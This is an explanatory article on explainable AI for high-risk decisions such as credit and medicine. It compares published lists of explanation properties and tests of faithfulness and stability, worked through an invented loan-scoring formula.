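# Which properties explanations of AI decisions should have for stakeholders in high-risk domains

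## What is an explanation of an AI decision, and who needs one?

An explanation of an AI decision is information that helps a person understand how an AI system arrived at an output, such as a credit score or a diagnosis. The research field that develops methods for producing such information is called explainable AI, or XAI. It has no agreed definition of explainability. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) collects several from financial regulation. US regulators define explainability as how an AI system uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wants the people affected by an outcome to be able to understand how it came about.

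These definitions suit different readers. A technical explanation that satisfies a bank's risk department may be useless to the bank's customer. Researchers, lawyers and standards bodies have therefore drawn up lists of properties an explanation should have, such as being accurate about the model and understandable to its reader. The lists matter most where an error can cause someone to lose a job, a home or their health.

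### A model and its decision

Most of these lists concern machine-learning models. Such a model is a mathematical rule that turns inputs (facts about a case, or the pixels of an X-ray) into an output. Developers fit the rule to past cases until its outputs are accurate enough, rather than writing it by hand. The output may be a number, a category or a probability. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 90% probability that an image contains a tumour. The decision follows when a person or another rule acts on the output.

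Take an invented lender with a very small model:

Score = 5 × income − 4 × debt + 3 × years in job

Income and debt are in tens of thousands of euros. The lender approves any application that scores at least 20. One applicant earns €30,000 a year, owes €20,000 and has two years in the current job. This applicant scores 15 − 8 + 6 = 13, so the lender refuses the loan. The average applicant earns €40,000, owes €10,000, has four years in the job and scores 28.

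A local explanation covers one decision, such as this refusal. A global explanation covers how the model behaves in general, and here the formula itself is one. In *How should AI decisions be explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024), "The loan was rejected due to a low income" is a local explanation, while "every applicant with income above 100k is given a loan" is a global one. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, developers and regulators mostly need the global kind, and individual customers the local kind.

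### Readable models and opaque ones

Anyone who can multiply can check the lender's result. The literature calls such models interpretable, transparent or white-box. Besides weighted sums they include small decision trees and short lists of if-then rules. A real example is the credit score that the German credit bureau SCHUFA introduced in March 2026. SCHUFA awards points for twelve criteria and adds them up, on a scale from 100 to 999. Its previous method used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*

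An opaque model, or black box, is one that people cannot read in this way. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes models that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from models that their owners keep secret. Deep neural networks, which pass the inputs through many layers of calculation, tend to be too complicated. Even a simple formula such as a weighted sum is more than a reader can take in when it has hundreds or thousands of inputs.

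People usually choose an opaque model for its accuracy, but researchers dispute how much accuracy it adds. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that advanced models can predict better but are often harder to explain. Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. Her best-known case is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. It needs more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is about as accurate.

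More recent evidence supports this, with a qualification. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) compared models on regression benchmarks, which test how well a model predicts a number. The best readable model was the explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input and for some combinations of inputs. On average it ranked better than XGBoost, a standard black-box method, though a gap between readable and black-box models remained overall. Credit, hiring and benefits decisions often use similar tables of data, so a lender cannot assume it needs an opaque model. Images are a harder case. Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains there, but argues that developers can build some readability into image models too.

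### Explanations added afterwards

When a model is opaque, developers can add an explanation after it produces an output. There are several types of these post hoc methods.

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. One of the most common methods is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found it among the methods that UK financial firms use most. SHAP measures contributions against the model's average prediction. For a weighted sum whose inputs vary independently of one another, the contribution of an input is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value:

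| Input | Weight | Applicant | Average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€10,000s) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 × (3 − 4) = −5 |
| Debt (€10,000s) | −4 | 2 | 1 | −4 × (2 − 1) = −4 |
| Years in job | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 × (2 − 4) = −6 |

The attributions add up to −15, the difference between the average applicant's score of 28 and this applicant's score of 13. Years in the job lowered the score most, even though income has a larger weight, because the applicant is further below average on years in the job. The attributions compare the applicant with the average applicant, not with the approval line, which is only seven points from this applicant's score.

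These numbers took only three multiplications because the formula's weights were visible. An opaque model has no such weights to read, so someone has to run it repeatedly on altered inputs and record how the output changes. In outline, SHAP starts from the average, switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, and measures how far the output moves at each step. The order of the switches makes no difference in the loan formula, but it would if the lender doubled the weight on debt for anyone earning less than €35,000. Switching income before debt would then lower the applicant's score by 9 points, and switching it after debt would lower it by 13. SHAP averages over all possible orders, which gives −11 for income. With 20 inputs there are already more than a million combinations, so in practice programs estimate the values from a sample.

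*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the other widely known attribution method. LIME generates many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the opaque model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The simple model is the explanation for that one case. A straight-line model fitted to the loan formula would just return the weights 5, −4 and 3. In the paper's medical example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can judge whether that makes sense.

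Such a simple model only approximates the original. Rudin points out that an explanation that matched the original model everywhere could replace it. Lundberg and Lee start from a similar idea, that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions, with the example of someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have received it on £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible. But several different changes would usually lead to the better outcome, and Wachter and colleagues suggest that a varied set may help a person more than the single smallest change, which could involve something the person cannot alter. The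 lender can give such an explanation without revealing how the model works.

An explanation can also be a rule. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) looks for conditions that are enough to settle the model's output almost regardless of the other inputs. For a model trained on data from the loan website Lending Club, one such rule was that if the credit score is 649 or less, the model predicts a "bad loan" (late payment or default). In the experiments, a rule qualified only if the model's output stayed the same in at least 95% of the cases the rule covered. The reader can see at once whether a rule applies to a new case, which is harder with a list of weights.

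An explanation can also point to similar past cases. For a loan decision, Fresz and colleagues suggest stating that similar applicants in the training data failed to repay, perhaps with those applicants' details. McDermid and colleagues compare reasoning from examples to the use of precedents in court.

### Who needs an explanation, and where

*XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček et al., 2025) sorts the readers of explanations into four roles and gives each a main purpose.

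Explanations can help the provider, who builds the system, improve it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on test data. Explanations generated with LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. A developer who saw only the accuracy figure would have had no reason to distrust the model.

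The deployer is whoever uses the system, such as a bank or a hospital. Deployers want to check the system's outputs against professional knowledge, as the doctor does with the flu prediction.

The decision subject is the person the system decides about. According to Krutský and colleagues, this person mainly wants to find out how to change the decision. Wachter and colleagues list two other aims, to understand why the system made the decision and to have grounds to contest it. A refused applicant may want all three, and an explanation that serves one aim does not necessarily serve the others.

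The auditor checks the system against rules. McDermid and colleagues describe two neural networks with similar accuracy (86.5% and 87.1%) that predict whether an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. Feature attribution showed that one network gave almost no importance to the patient's age and gender, while the other gave them noticeably more. This difference gives a regulator something specific to ask about, but it does not prove that the first network is fairer, because a model can disadvantage a group without using the attribute that defines it.

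Dividing stakeholders into four roles is a simplification. McDermid and colleagues identify eight groups, including insurers, accident investigators and the courts, and note that one person may have several purposes at once.

A domain is high-risk when a system's errors can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. McDermid and colleagues call systems critical if they directly affect human well-being, life or liberty. These include software that only advises a human expert, for example on a prison sentence, and machines that act by themselves, such as highly automated cars. The European Union's AI Act has its own list of high-risk areas, which includes employment, education and migration.

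### Explaining an output and justifying a decision

The attribution of −6 for years in the job describes how the refused applicant's score arose. It gives no reason why a year in a job should be worth three points, or why the lender should count job tenure at all. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) distinguish an explanation, which describes how a decision was made, from a justification, which gives reasons meant to make the decision acceptable.

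Publishing how a credit score is calculated does not settle whether its criteria are reasonable, as complaints about Germany's SCHUFA score show. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the consumer federation vzbv, examines complaints that reached German consumer advice centres between March and May 2026, after SCHUFA had switched to its readable score. Some people could not find out which factors had lowered their rating. Others knew the criterion and objected to it. One asked what their flat had to do with their finances, and another, who regularly compared prices, had lost points for changing providers. These are selected, striking cases, and vzbv warns that they allow no conclusion about how common such complaints are.

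Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, go further and argue that understanding why a decision is correct serves fairness, trust and the ability to contest decisions better than seeing how the algorithm works. XAI methods cannot provide that understanding on their own. McDermid and colleagues observe that an input gets its weight because it helped the model produce accurate results in training, and that the reasons for relying on it trace back to choices people made when building the system. To justify the refusal, the lender would need evidence that short job tenure predicts missed payments and an argument that it is fair to hold short tenure against an applicant.

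## Which properties do the published lists name?

The published lists range from four properties to 36, and they rarely use the same names. The main lists all require an explanation to describe the model accurately. They differ on what else an explanation needs and on whether to cover the process around it, such as a way to object. Most of the lists draw on research papers and several build on one another, so a property that recurs does not necessarily have independent support.

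### Sokol and Flach's fact sheets

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) proposed that every explanation method come with a standard sheet describing its abilities and limits. To decide what belonged on the sheet, Sokol and Flach collected criteria, whether stated or implicitly used, from papers that introduced explanation methods and from computer science and social science papers that proposed criteria for them.

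The sheet has 36 items under five headings. The functional items cover which models and data a method works with, and the operational items cover how people use it and what they need to know beforehand. The safety items cover whether explanations leak training data or help someone game the model, and the validation items cover how researchers have tested the method. Many of these items describe a method without ranking it. For example, a method that explains single decisions is no better or worse than one that explains the whole model.

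The fifth heading, usability, has eleven items and comes closest to the later lists. "Soundness" means that the explanation is true to the model, and "completeness" means that it also holds for similar cases. Other items draw on research into how people explain things to each other, and Sokol and Flach illustrate two of them with loans. Under "actionability", an explanation that mentions the applicant's number of active loans is better than one that mentions age, because the applicant can pay off a loan. Under "chronology", if an applicant has three loans and paying off any one of them would be enough to get approved, people find the most recent loan the most natural reason for the refusal.

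Some of the listed properties conflict. "Coherence" requires an explanation to fit what the reader already believes, while "novelty" requires it to contain something surprising. A system can balance the two only if it has some record of what the reader knows.

### Nauta and colleagues' twelve properties

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, drew twelve properties from conceptual writing about what makes an explanation good. They grouped different words for similar ideas and tried to keep the overlap between properties small. All twelve names begin with "Co". Six concern the content of an explanation, three its presentation and three its user. The researchers used these properties to sort the tests in 361 papers from major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. The invented lender from the previous section, which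 refused an applicant who scored 13 when 20 was enough, can illustrate most of the properties.

Correctness means that the explanation is faithful to the model. If the lender told the applicant that age had lowered the score, the explanation would be incorrect, because the formula does not use age. Correctness does not depend on whether the refusal was a good decision.

Completeness is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. Nauta and colleagues distinguish between describing how the model works internally and accounting for its output. The loan formula does both. The three attributions (−5 for income, −4 for debt and −6 for years in the job) account for the whole 15-point gap between this applicant and the average one but do not reveal the formula. "Your debt lowered your score" is correct but accounts for only four of the 15 points.

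Consistency means that identical inputs get identical explanations. A program that estimates SHAP values from a random sample can violate this by giving the same applicant slightly different numbers on each run. Continuity means that similar inputs get similar explanations, as long as the model gives them nearly the same output. For example, if the applicant earned €100 more, the attribution for income would move only from −5 to −4.95.

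Contrastivity is how well an explanation distinguishes the outcome from one that did not happen. "With an income of €44,000 you would have received the loan" does this directly. The attributions do it less well because they compare against the average applicant. Covariate complexity concerns the inputs, or covariates, that an explanation mentions and how they interact. Income and debt are easy to understand separately, but a rule that doubles the weight on debt below a certain income is harder.

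Three simpler properties concern presentation. Compactness is the explanation's size. An explanation that lists three inputs is easier to take in than one that lists all 250 criteria of SCHUFA's old credit score. Composition is the explanation's format and organisation, such as whether the lender uses a table, a chart or a sentence. Confidence is whether the explanation includes a measure of certainty about the model's output or about the explanation itself.

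Context is how well the explanation suits its user's needs and expertise, which differ between an applicant and a bank's risk department. Coherence is how well the explanation agrees with what the user already knows or believes. Controllability is whether the user can correct the explanation or interact with it. For example, an applicant who could enter a debt of zero would see the score rise to 21, enough for the loan.

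Coherence is easy to mistake for correctness. Suppose the lender's past data contained errors, and the model learned to give higher scores to applicants with more debt. A correct explanation would show that debt raised the score, which a loan officer would find absurd. An explanation that hid the flaw would seem more sensible but be less useful. Nauta and colleagues therefore want researchers to test coherence and correctness separately, which often did not happen. Of the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, a third offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing examples. Another 73 measured only one of the twelve properties, often coherence.

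### Shorter lists

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares properties by their formulas, because the same property may be called robustness in one paper and stability or even fidelity in another. The formulas came from five years of papers at two large machine-learning conferences, the works those papers cited, and keyword searches. Almost all of them measured one of four things: robustness to changes in the input, fidelity to the model, compactness, and homogeneity. Homogeneity means that explanations are equally good for different groups of people. A lender's explanations would lack it if they were faithful for men but unreliable for women.

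Subhash's list of four properties and Nauta's list of twelve cover different things, although Subhash and colleagues write that their approach unifies the twelve into four. A formula can measure an explanation's length but not whether it meets a particular reader's needs, so Subhash's list of formulas omits much of what Nauta and colleagues classify under the user. Nauta and colleagues also excluded fairness from their review, so homogeneity, the fairness property on Subhash's list, adds to the twelve instead of merging any of them.

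The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) consulted more widely, through a public workshop and comment period, and arrived at the four principles in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). The "explanation" principle requires only that a system supply some evidence or reasons, whatever their quality. "Meaningful" requires that the intended readers understand them, and "explanation accuracy" requires that they correctly reflect how the system produced its output. "Knowledge limits" requires a system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough. For example, a bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it cannot find a bird. This principle goes beyond Nauta's confidence property, which a lender could satisfy by attaching a low probability to a score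 it should never have calculated.

Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025), in *How should an explanation be?*, drew up a technical list and a legal list of properties. The technical list contains complexity, fidelity, accuracy, robustness and homogeneity. To compile it, they started from three well-known publications, one of them by Subhash and colleagues, and then reviewed related papers. They write that they kept the properties common to all the papers they considered, but they cite only Subhash and colleagues for the definition of homogeneity.

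They distinguish fidelity from accuracy. Suppose the lender explains its model with the rule "we refuse applicants who earn less than €35,000". The rule's fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the model, and its accuracy is how often it correctly predicts whether an applicant will repay.

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues compiled the legal list by combining three surveys of European explanation requirements with their own reading of the laws. Two of its five properties determine what an explanation has to contain. "Normativity" means that the content follows the laws that apply to the decision, and "purposefulness" means that it serves the aims behind those laws, such as protecting people from harm or enabling them to act. The other three are truthfulness, intelligibility and accessibility. Truthfulness depends on four of the technical properties (fidelity, accuracy, robustness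 and homogeneity), and intelligibility is close to the remaining one, complexity. Accessibility has no technical counterpart, because it concerns how easily people can find and obtain the explanation, for example on a lender's website.

### From twelve properties to seventeen

Fresz and colleagues chose Nauta's list as the basis for their study of European law because they judged it the most complete. They also found it more specific than the alternatives, which made it easier to discuss legal requirements property by property. Legal requirements can also cover how an organisation produces and handles explanations, so they added five properties of this process and kept to names beginning with "Co".

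"Consilience" concerns whether the organisation should use more than one explanation method and check whether the results agree. "Computations" concerns when the explanation has to be available, since some users need it with the output and others can wait hours. "Coverage" is the scope of the explanation, which can be one decision, the whole model or the influence of the training data. "Counterability" means people have a process for objecting to a decision or its explanation. "Constancy" means the organisation can store the explanation and examine it later.

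Consilience is not entirely new, since Nauta and colleagues had already found papers that measured agreement between explanation methods. They classified this test as a measure of coherence, and *EXCODER* (2026), which explains models that classify time series, follows them. The test fits awkwardly under coherence because a second explanation method is not prior knowledge. Fresz and colleagues instead treat agreement as a possible sign of correctness. They recommend it as a substitute because most current methods cannot guarantee correctness, but they admit that there is no established way to resolve disagreements between methods.

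For the loan formula, LIME gives income the largest weight, while SHAP gives years in the job the largest contribution relative to the average. Both are correct because they measure different quantities, which makes disagreement between the two methods hard to interpret.

### From seventeen to six

Krutský and colleagues wanted a list short enough for a chart that would help organisations choose an explanation method based on people's roles and the harm a system can do. They merged twelve of the seventeen properties into six and dropped the other five.

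Their "faithfulness" combines correctness, completeness and confidence, and their "robustness" combines consistency and continuity. "Intuitiveness" means that lay users can understand the explanation, and combines covariate complexity, compactness and composition. "Verifiability" means that someone can compare the explanation with expert knowledge, and loosely includes coherence. "Actionability" means that the explanation suggests ways to change the model or its output, and combines contrastivity and controllability. "Scalability" means that the explanation is practical to compute even for large models, and includes computations.

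Replacing coherence with verifiability is an improvement. An explanation showing that the lender's model rewards debt has low coherence because it contradicts what loan officers know, but it is highly verifiable because they can use that knowledge to check it and discover the model's flaw.

The merger into faithfulness is less convincing. Krutský and colleagues argue that an explanation that covers only part of a model's behaviour is unfaithful to the rest. But "your debt lowered your score" is true but incomplete, and an applicant who receives it has a different problem from one who receives a false reason. A single faithfulness rating would not show whether an explanation was incomplete or false. Confidence fits even less well, because the loan formula is a perfect explanation of its own scores and contains no probability.

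Krutský and colleagues also give a reason for each property they dropped:

- They dropped coverage because the choice between a local and a global explanation runs parallel to their framework. This is reasonable. Neither scope is better in itself, and an organisation can settle the scope first and then apply the six properties.
- They dropped context because the chart already includes the reader's role. But two refused applicants have the same role and may differ greatly in what they understand. Context is also where Nauta and colleagues mainly file the cost of acting on an explanation's advice, which matters for actionability.
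- They dropped constancy because a computer can save any explanation. Being able to save something does not mean that anyone will. Fresz and colleagues also want a record of how the person who made the decision interpreted an ambiguous explanation, such as an image with highlighted regions, and no explanation method produces that by itself.
- They dropped consilience because it concerns the system as a whole more than any one method. That is true, but it removes the substitute that Fresz and colleagues recommend when nobody can guarantee faithfulness, the property that Krutský and colleagues call essential in every use.
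- They dropped counterability for the same reason. No algorithm for calculating attributions comes with a complaints office, so the property cannot help an organisation choose between algorithms.

The last omission matters most to the decision subject. If the lender had recorded two years in the job when the applicant had worked there for five, the correct score would be 22, enough for the loan. An explanation with all six properties could reveal the mistake, but the applicant would still need someone with the authority to correct it. The six properties are suited to choosing a method, but an organisation that treated them as all it owes a refused applicant would leave out the step that gets the decision reversed.

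### The names side by side

The table matches the lists by meaning, and many matches are approximate. The third column uses Nauta's names, plus "computations" and "counterability" from Fresz and colleagues. A dash means the list has no clear counterpart.

| Property | Sokol and Flach | Nauta and colleagues, extended by Fresz and colleagues | Subhash and colleagues | Phillips and colleagues (NIST) | Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues | Krutský and colleagues |
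|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Soundness | Correctness | Fidelity | Explanation accuracy | Fidelity, truthfulness | Faithfulness |
| Completeness | Completeness | Completeness | – | – | Truthfulness | Faithfulness |
| Stability | Explanation invariance | Consistency, continuity | Robustness | – | Robustness | Robustness |
| Compactness | Parsimony | Compactness | Compactness | – | Complexity | Intuitiveness |
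| Comprehensibility | Complexity | Covariate complexity, composition | – | Meaningful | Complexity, intelligibility | Intuitiveness |
| Relation to prior knowledge | Coherence | Coherence | – | – | – | Verifiability |
| Actionability | Actionability | Contrastivity, controllability | – | – | – | Actionability |
| Fit with the reader's needs | Personalisation | Context | – | Meaningful | Purposefulness | – |
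| Certainty | Explanation quality | Confidence | – | Knowledge limits | – | Faithfulness |
| Equal quality across groups | – | – | Homogeneity | – | Homogeneity | – |
| Computing time | Computational complexity | Computations | – | – | – | Scalability |
| A way to object | – | Counterability | – | – | – | – |

The lists use some of the same words for different properties. NIST calls an explanation accurate if it correctly reflects how the system worked, while Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues call it accurate if it correctly predicts new cases. Nauta and colleagues call a method consistent if it gives the same explanation for the same input. Sokol and Flach call that stable and use "consistent" mainly for similar explanations of similar cases, which Nauta and colleagues call continuity. A bank that asks a supplier for "consistent explanations" could therefore receive test results for either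 property.

### Names without specifications

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that shared names would not solve the whole problem. They say researchers often discuss properties without stating which aspect of the model's behaviour a property should capture, or why it matters for the task. Their example is a mammogram on which an explanation method highlights a lesion. The highlighting may be faithful to the model, but if the radiologist had already found the lesion, it adds nothing about risk factors, the diagnosis or what to do next. Whether the explanation is complete depends on what the radiologist needs it for.

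Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024. It classed 77% of them as proposing a new method, but only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. A manual check of 25 answers agreed with the model 88% of the time, so the figures are approximate. The team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The survey is weak evidence about banks or hospitals that must satisfy a regulator, because the sample is small and only three respondents named regulatory compliance as a goal.

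Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanation research needs theoretical foundations now. An objection is that methods that work might come before the theory, as they did in deep learning. They reply that deep learning researchers could measure progress by the accuracy of predictions. Explanation research has no comparable measure, so more methods would probably add to the confusion.

They want researchers to state what they are explaining, to whom, and which properties the task requires. Researchers should also state which part of the model's behaviour the explanation covers and why that is enough. Each claim should come with a test that it could fail, and researchers should try the explanation with its intended users in a realistic setting. The required properties would vary with the purpose. A regulator auditing a model might put robustness first, while a developer debugging one interactively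 might care more about speed.

A specification for the refused applicant could require an explanation of that one refusal, for someone who wants to reapply. The explanation would list, for each input, the smallest change that would be enough for approval if the other inputs stayed the same. The lender would test it by entering each change into the model and checking that the score reaches 20. An explanation that passes would list an income of €44,000, a debt of €2,500, or four years and four months in the job. The three attributions are correct, consistent and compact, but they would fail because they do not show how much has to change.

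## How can one tell whether an explanation is true to the model and stable?

Anyone can check an explanation of the loan formula against the formula itself. To test an explanation of an opaque model, researchers change the inputs or the model and observe how the output and the explanation change. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Stability is how little the explanation changes in response to changes that should not matter. Stable explanations can still be unfaithful. If a lender told every refused applicant "your income was too low", its explanations would be perfectly stable, but many would be false.

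In the survey of people who use explanation methods by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 23.5% of respondents said they had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. 44.1% said they had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests coherence rather than faithfulness.

### Replacing inputs in order of importance

If an explanation ranks the inputs correctly, replacing the top-ranked ones should move the output quickly. The attributions for the refused applicant put years in the job first (−6), then income (−5), then debt (−4). Suppose a false explanation puts debt first, then income, then years. To compare the two, reset the inputs to the average applicant's values in each order and record the score:

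| Order of replacement | Start | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years, income, debt | 13 | 19 | 24 | 28 |
| Debt, income, years | 13 | 17 | 22 | 28 |

Both orders end at the average applicant's score of 28, but the first gets there faster, so the first ranking is more faithful. A common summary is the average change over all steps, including the start:

Average change = [0 + (s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₀) + … + (s_L − s₀)] / (L + 1)

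Here s₀ is the original score and s₁ to s_L are the scores after each of the L replacements. The result is (0 + 6 + 11 + 15) / 4 = 8 for the first ranking and (0 + 4 + 9 + 15) / 4 = 7 for the second. For image classifiers, researchers replace patches of the picture in the same way and measure how fast the model's confidence in its answer falls.

Two related measures suit explanations that name only a few inputs. Let s be the model's support for its output, x the case, and R the inputs that the explanation names:

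Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R replaced)

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with everything except R replaced)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the output depended on the named inputs. Low sufficiency is good because it means the named inputs alone nearly preserve the output. A rise in the score means less support for a refusal. If the lender names only years in the job, resetting that input raises the score by 6 points, and resetting the other two instead raises it by 9. No other single input does better on either measure. But the first change brings the score to 19, which is still a refusal, and the second brings it to 22, which is an approval. An applicant told that short tenure was "the main reason" may be hearing the truth, even though they would still have been refused with a normal tenure and would have been approved if short tenure had been the only problem.

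### Predicting how the model will respond

Researchers can also test the sizes of the attributions. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a measure, ranging from −1 to 1, that compares each attribution with how much the prediction changes when someone alters that input. For the loan attributions it is 1, because resetting income, debt and years one at a time moves the score by 5, 4 and 6 points, exactly the sizes of their attributions. An explanation that gave income −5, debt −6 and years −4 would get −1. Those numbers also add up to −15, so checking only the total would not reveal the error.

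Infidelity is a stricter measure, since it compares the predicted change with the actual one:

Infidelity = average of (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

In this formula, f is the model, φ is the explanation's list of weights, and I is the amount by which the tester lowers each input (negative for an increase). Suppose an explanation gives years in the job a weight of 2 instead of the correct 3. If an applicant's years in the job increase by two, the explanation predicts a rise of 4 points, but the score rises by 6, so the squared error is 4. The correct weights produce no error for any change. The tester chooses which changes to average over, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this choice alters what the measure captures, since small random changes test resistance to noise, while changes to a few inputs test the effect of removing them.

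For LIME and similar methods, the natural measure is how well the simpler model fits the original near the case:

Local error = sum of w(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

The sum runs over altered copies z of the case, g is the simpler model, and w gives closer copies more weight. A simpler model that fits well near the case may fit badly further away. In one variant of the loan formula, the weight on debt doubles for anyone earning less than €35,000. A straight-line explanation with a debt weight of −8 fits perfectly for applicants below that income, including the refused applicant. It predicts that this applicant would score 7.5 after a €5,000 raise to €35,000, but the lender's model would give 15.5.

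### Models whose workings are known

A more direct test uses a model about which the tester already knows something. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), which tests explanations that language models write about other models, removes the most important input before training, such as glucose from a diabetes model. The new model cannot use glucose, so any explanation that still names it is false. This catches explanations that draw on general knowledge about diabetes instead of the model. (Whether language models give their true reasons for their own answers is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

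In the best-known early test of this kind, from 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, erasing what it had learned, and checked whether the maps changed. According to Sarpong and Commey, maps from guided backpropagation and deconvolution failed the check. A map that looks the same for a trained network and a randomized one cannot be explaining what the network learned. Passing proves much less, since a method's maps can change with the weights and still be uninformative.

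Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, built a benchmark in which the correct attributions follow from formulas. Each of three artificial tasks had 5,000 cases with 20 inputs, of which only five or six affected the answer. Katakam trained a neural network on each task and compared five attribution methods at default settings. One of them, AGOP-IxG, is Katakam's own. Two others, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient, work from the output's sensitivity to tiny changes in each input. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's ranking and the correct one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

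| Method | Simple weighted sum | Curved effects | Inputs that act jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

LIME did well on the weighted sum, where a straight-line approximation is appropriate, and worst on the other two tasks. On the task with joint effects, it gave 63% of its total attribution to irrelevant inputs, barely better than the 70% they would get if attribution were spread evenly over all 20 inputs. SHAP gave them 50%.

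These numbers probably overstate the methods' errors, because the attributions counted as correct describe the formula that generated the data, and the network may have learned something else. Katakam had added random noise to the answers, and the networks still reached 100% accuracy in training, so they must have memorised some of that noise, perhaps with the help of the irrelevant inputs. If so, an attribution to an irrelevant input could be faithful to the network. The comparison between methods is more informative than the absolute scores, although it covers only one type of network and the best-scoring method is the author's own. Someone given a LIME explanation of a complicated model has good reason to ask for a second check.

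### Why the tests can mislead

Testing an explanation by replacing inputs can create impossible cases. Suppose a customer owes €5,000 on a credit card with a €10,000 limit, so the record shows 50% utilisation. If a tester changes only the debt to €2,000, the record still shows 50% when it should show 20%. The training data contained no such record, so the model's output may change because the record is strange rather than because the debt mattered. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, avoid this by treating debt, limit and percentage as one block. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further and defines faithfulness to require that the model was trained on such altered inputs.

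Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed another remedy, called remove and retrain, in 2019. The tester removes the inputs that an explanation method ranks highest, trains a new model without them, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on the reduced data, those data are not unfamiliar to it. But accuracy may not fall if other inputs carry the same information. When Katakam applied the test to census data on income, removing the top 5–10% of inputs raised accuracy slightly for four of the five methods, from 81.5% to about 82%. On these data and on credit-card defaults, the five methods' overall results were about 0.4 and differed by less than 0.01, too little to choose between them. The test also evaluates a method's average ranking using a newly trained model, so it cannot show whether the explanation of a particular refusal was right.

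The measures can also contradict one another. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a small model that has four inputs, each either on or off. With all four on, the output is 20. Switching off one input at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations of this output rank the inputs differently:

| Explanation | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
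|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the most faithful by one measure. A gives the exact effect of switching off each input alone. But the inputs interact, and the first two alone produce an output of only 1, while the second and third produce 7. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a requirement to be "faithful" is incomplete until it specifies the explanation's claim, which comparisons count, and how to combine them. The example is artificial and doesn't show how often real explanations conflict in this way. However, Sarpong and Commey report earlier experiments in which the method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another, and they recommend reporting several measures and the disagreements between them. A bank whose supplier promises "95%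 faithful" explanations should therefore ask which measure the supplier used and why it fits the bank's purpose.

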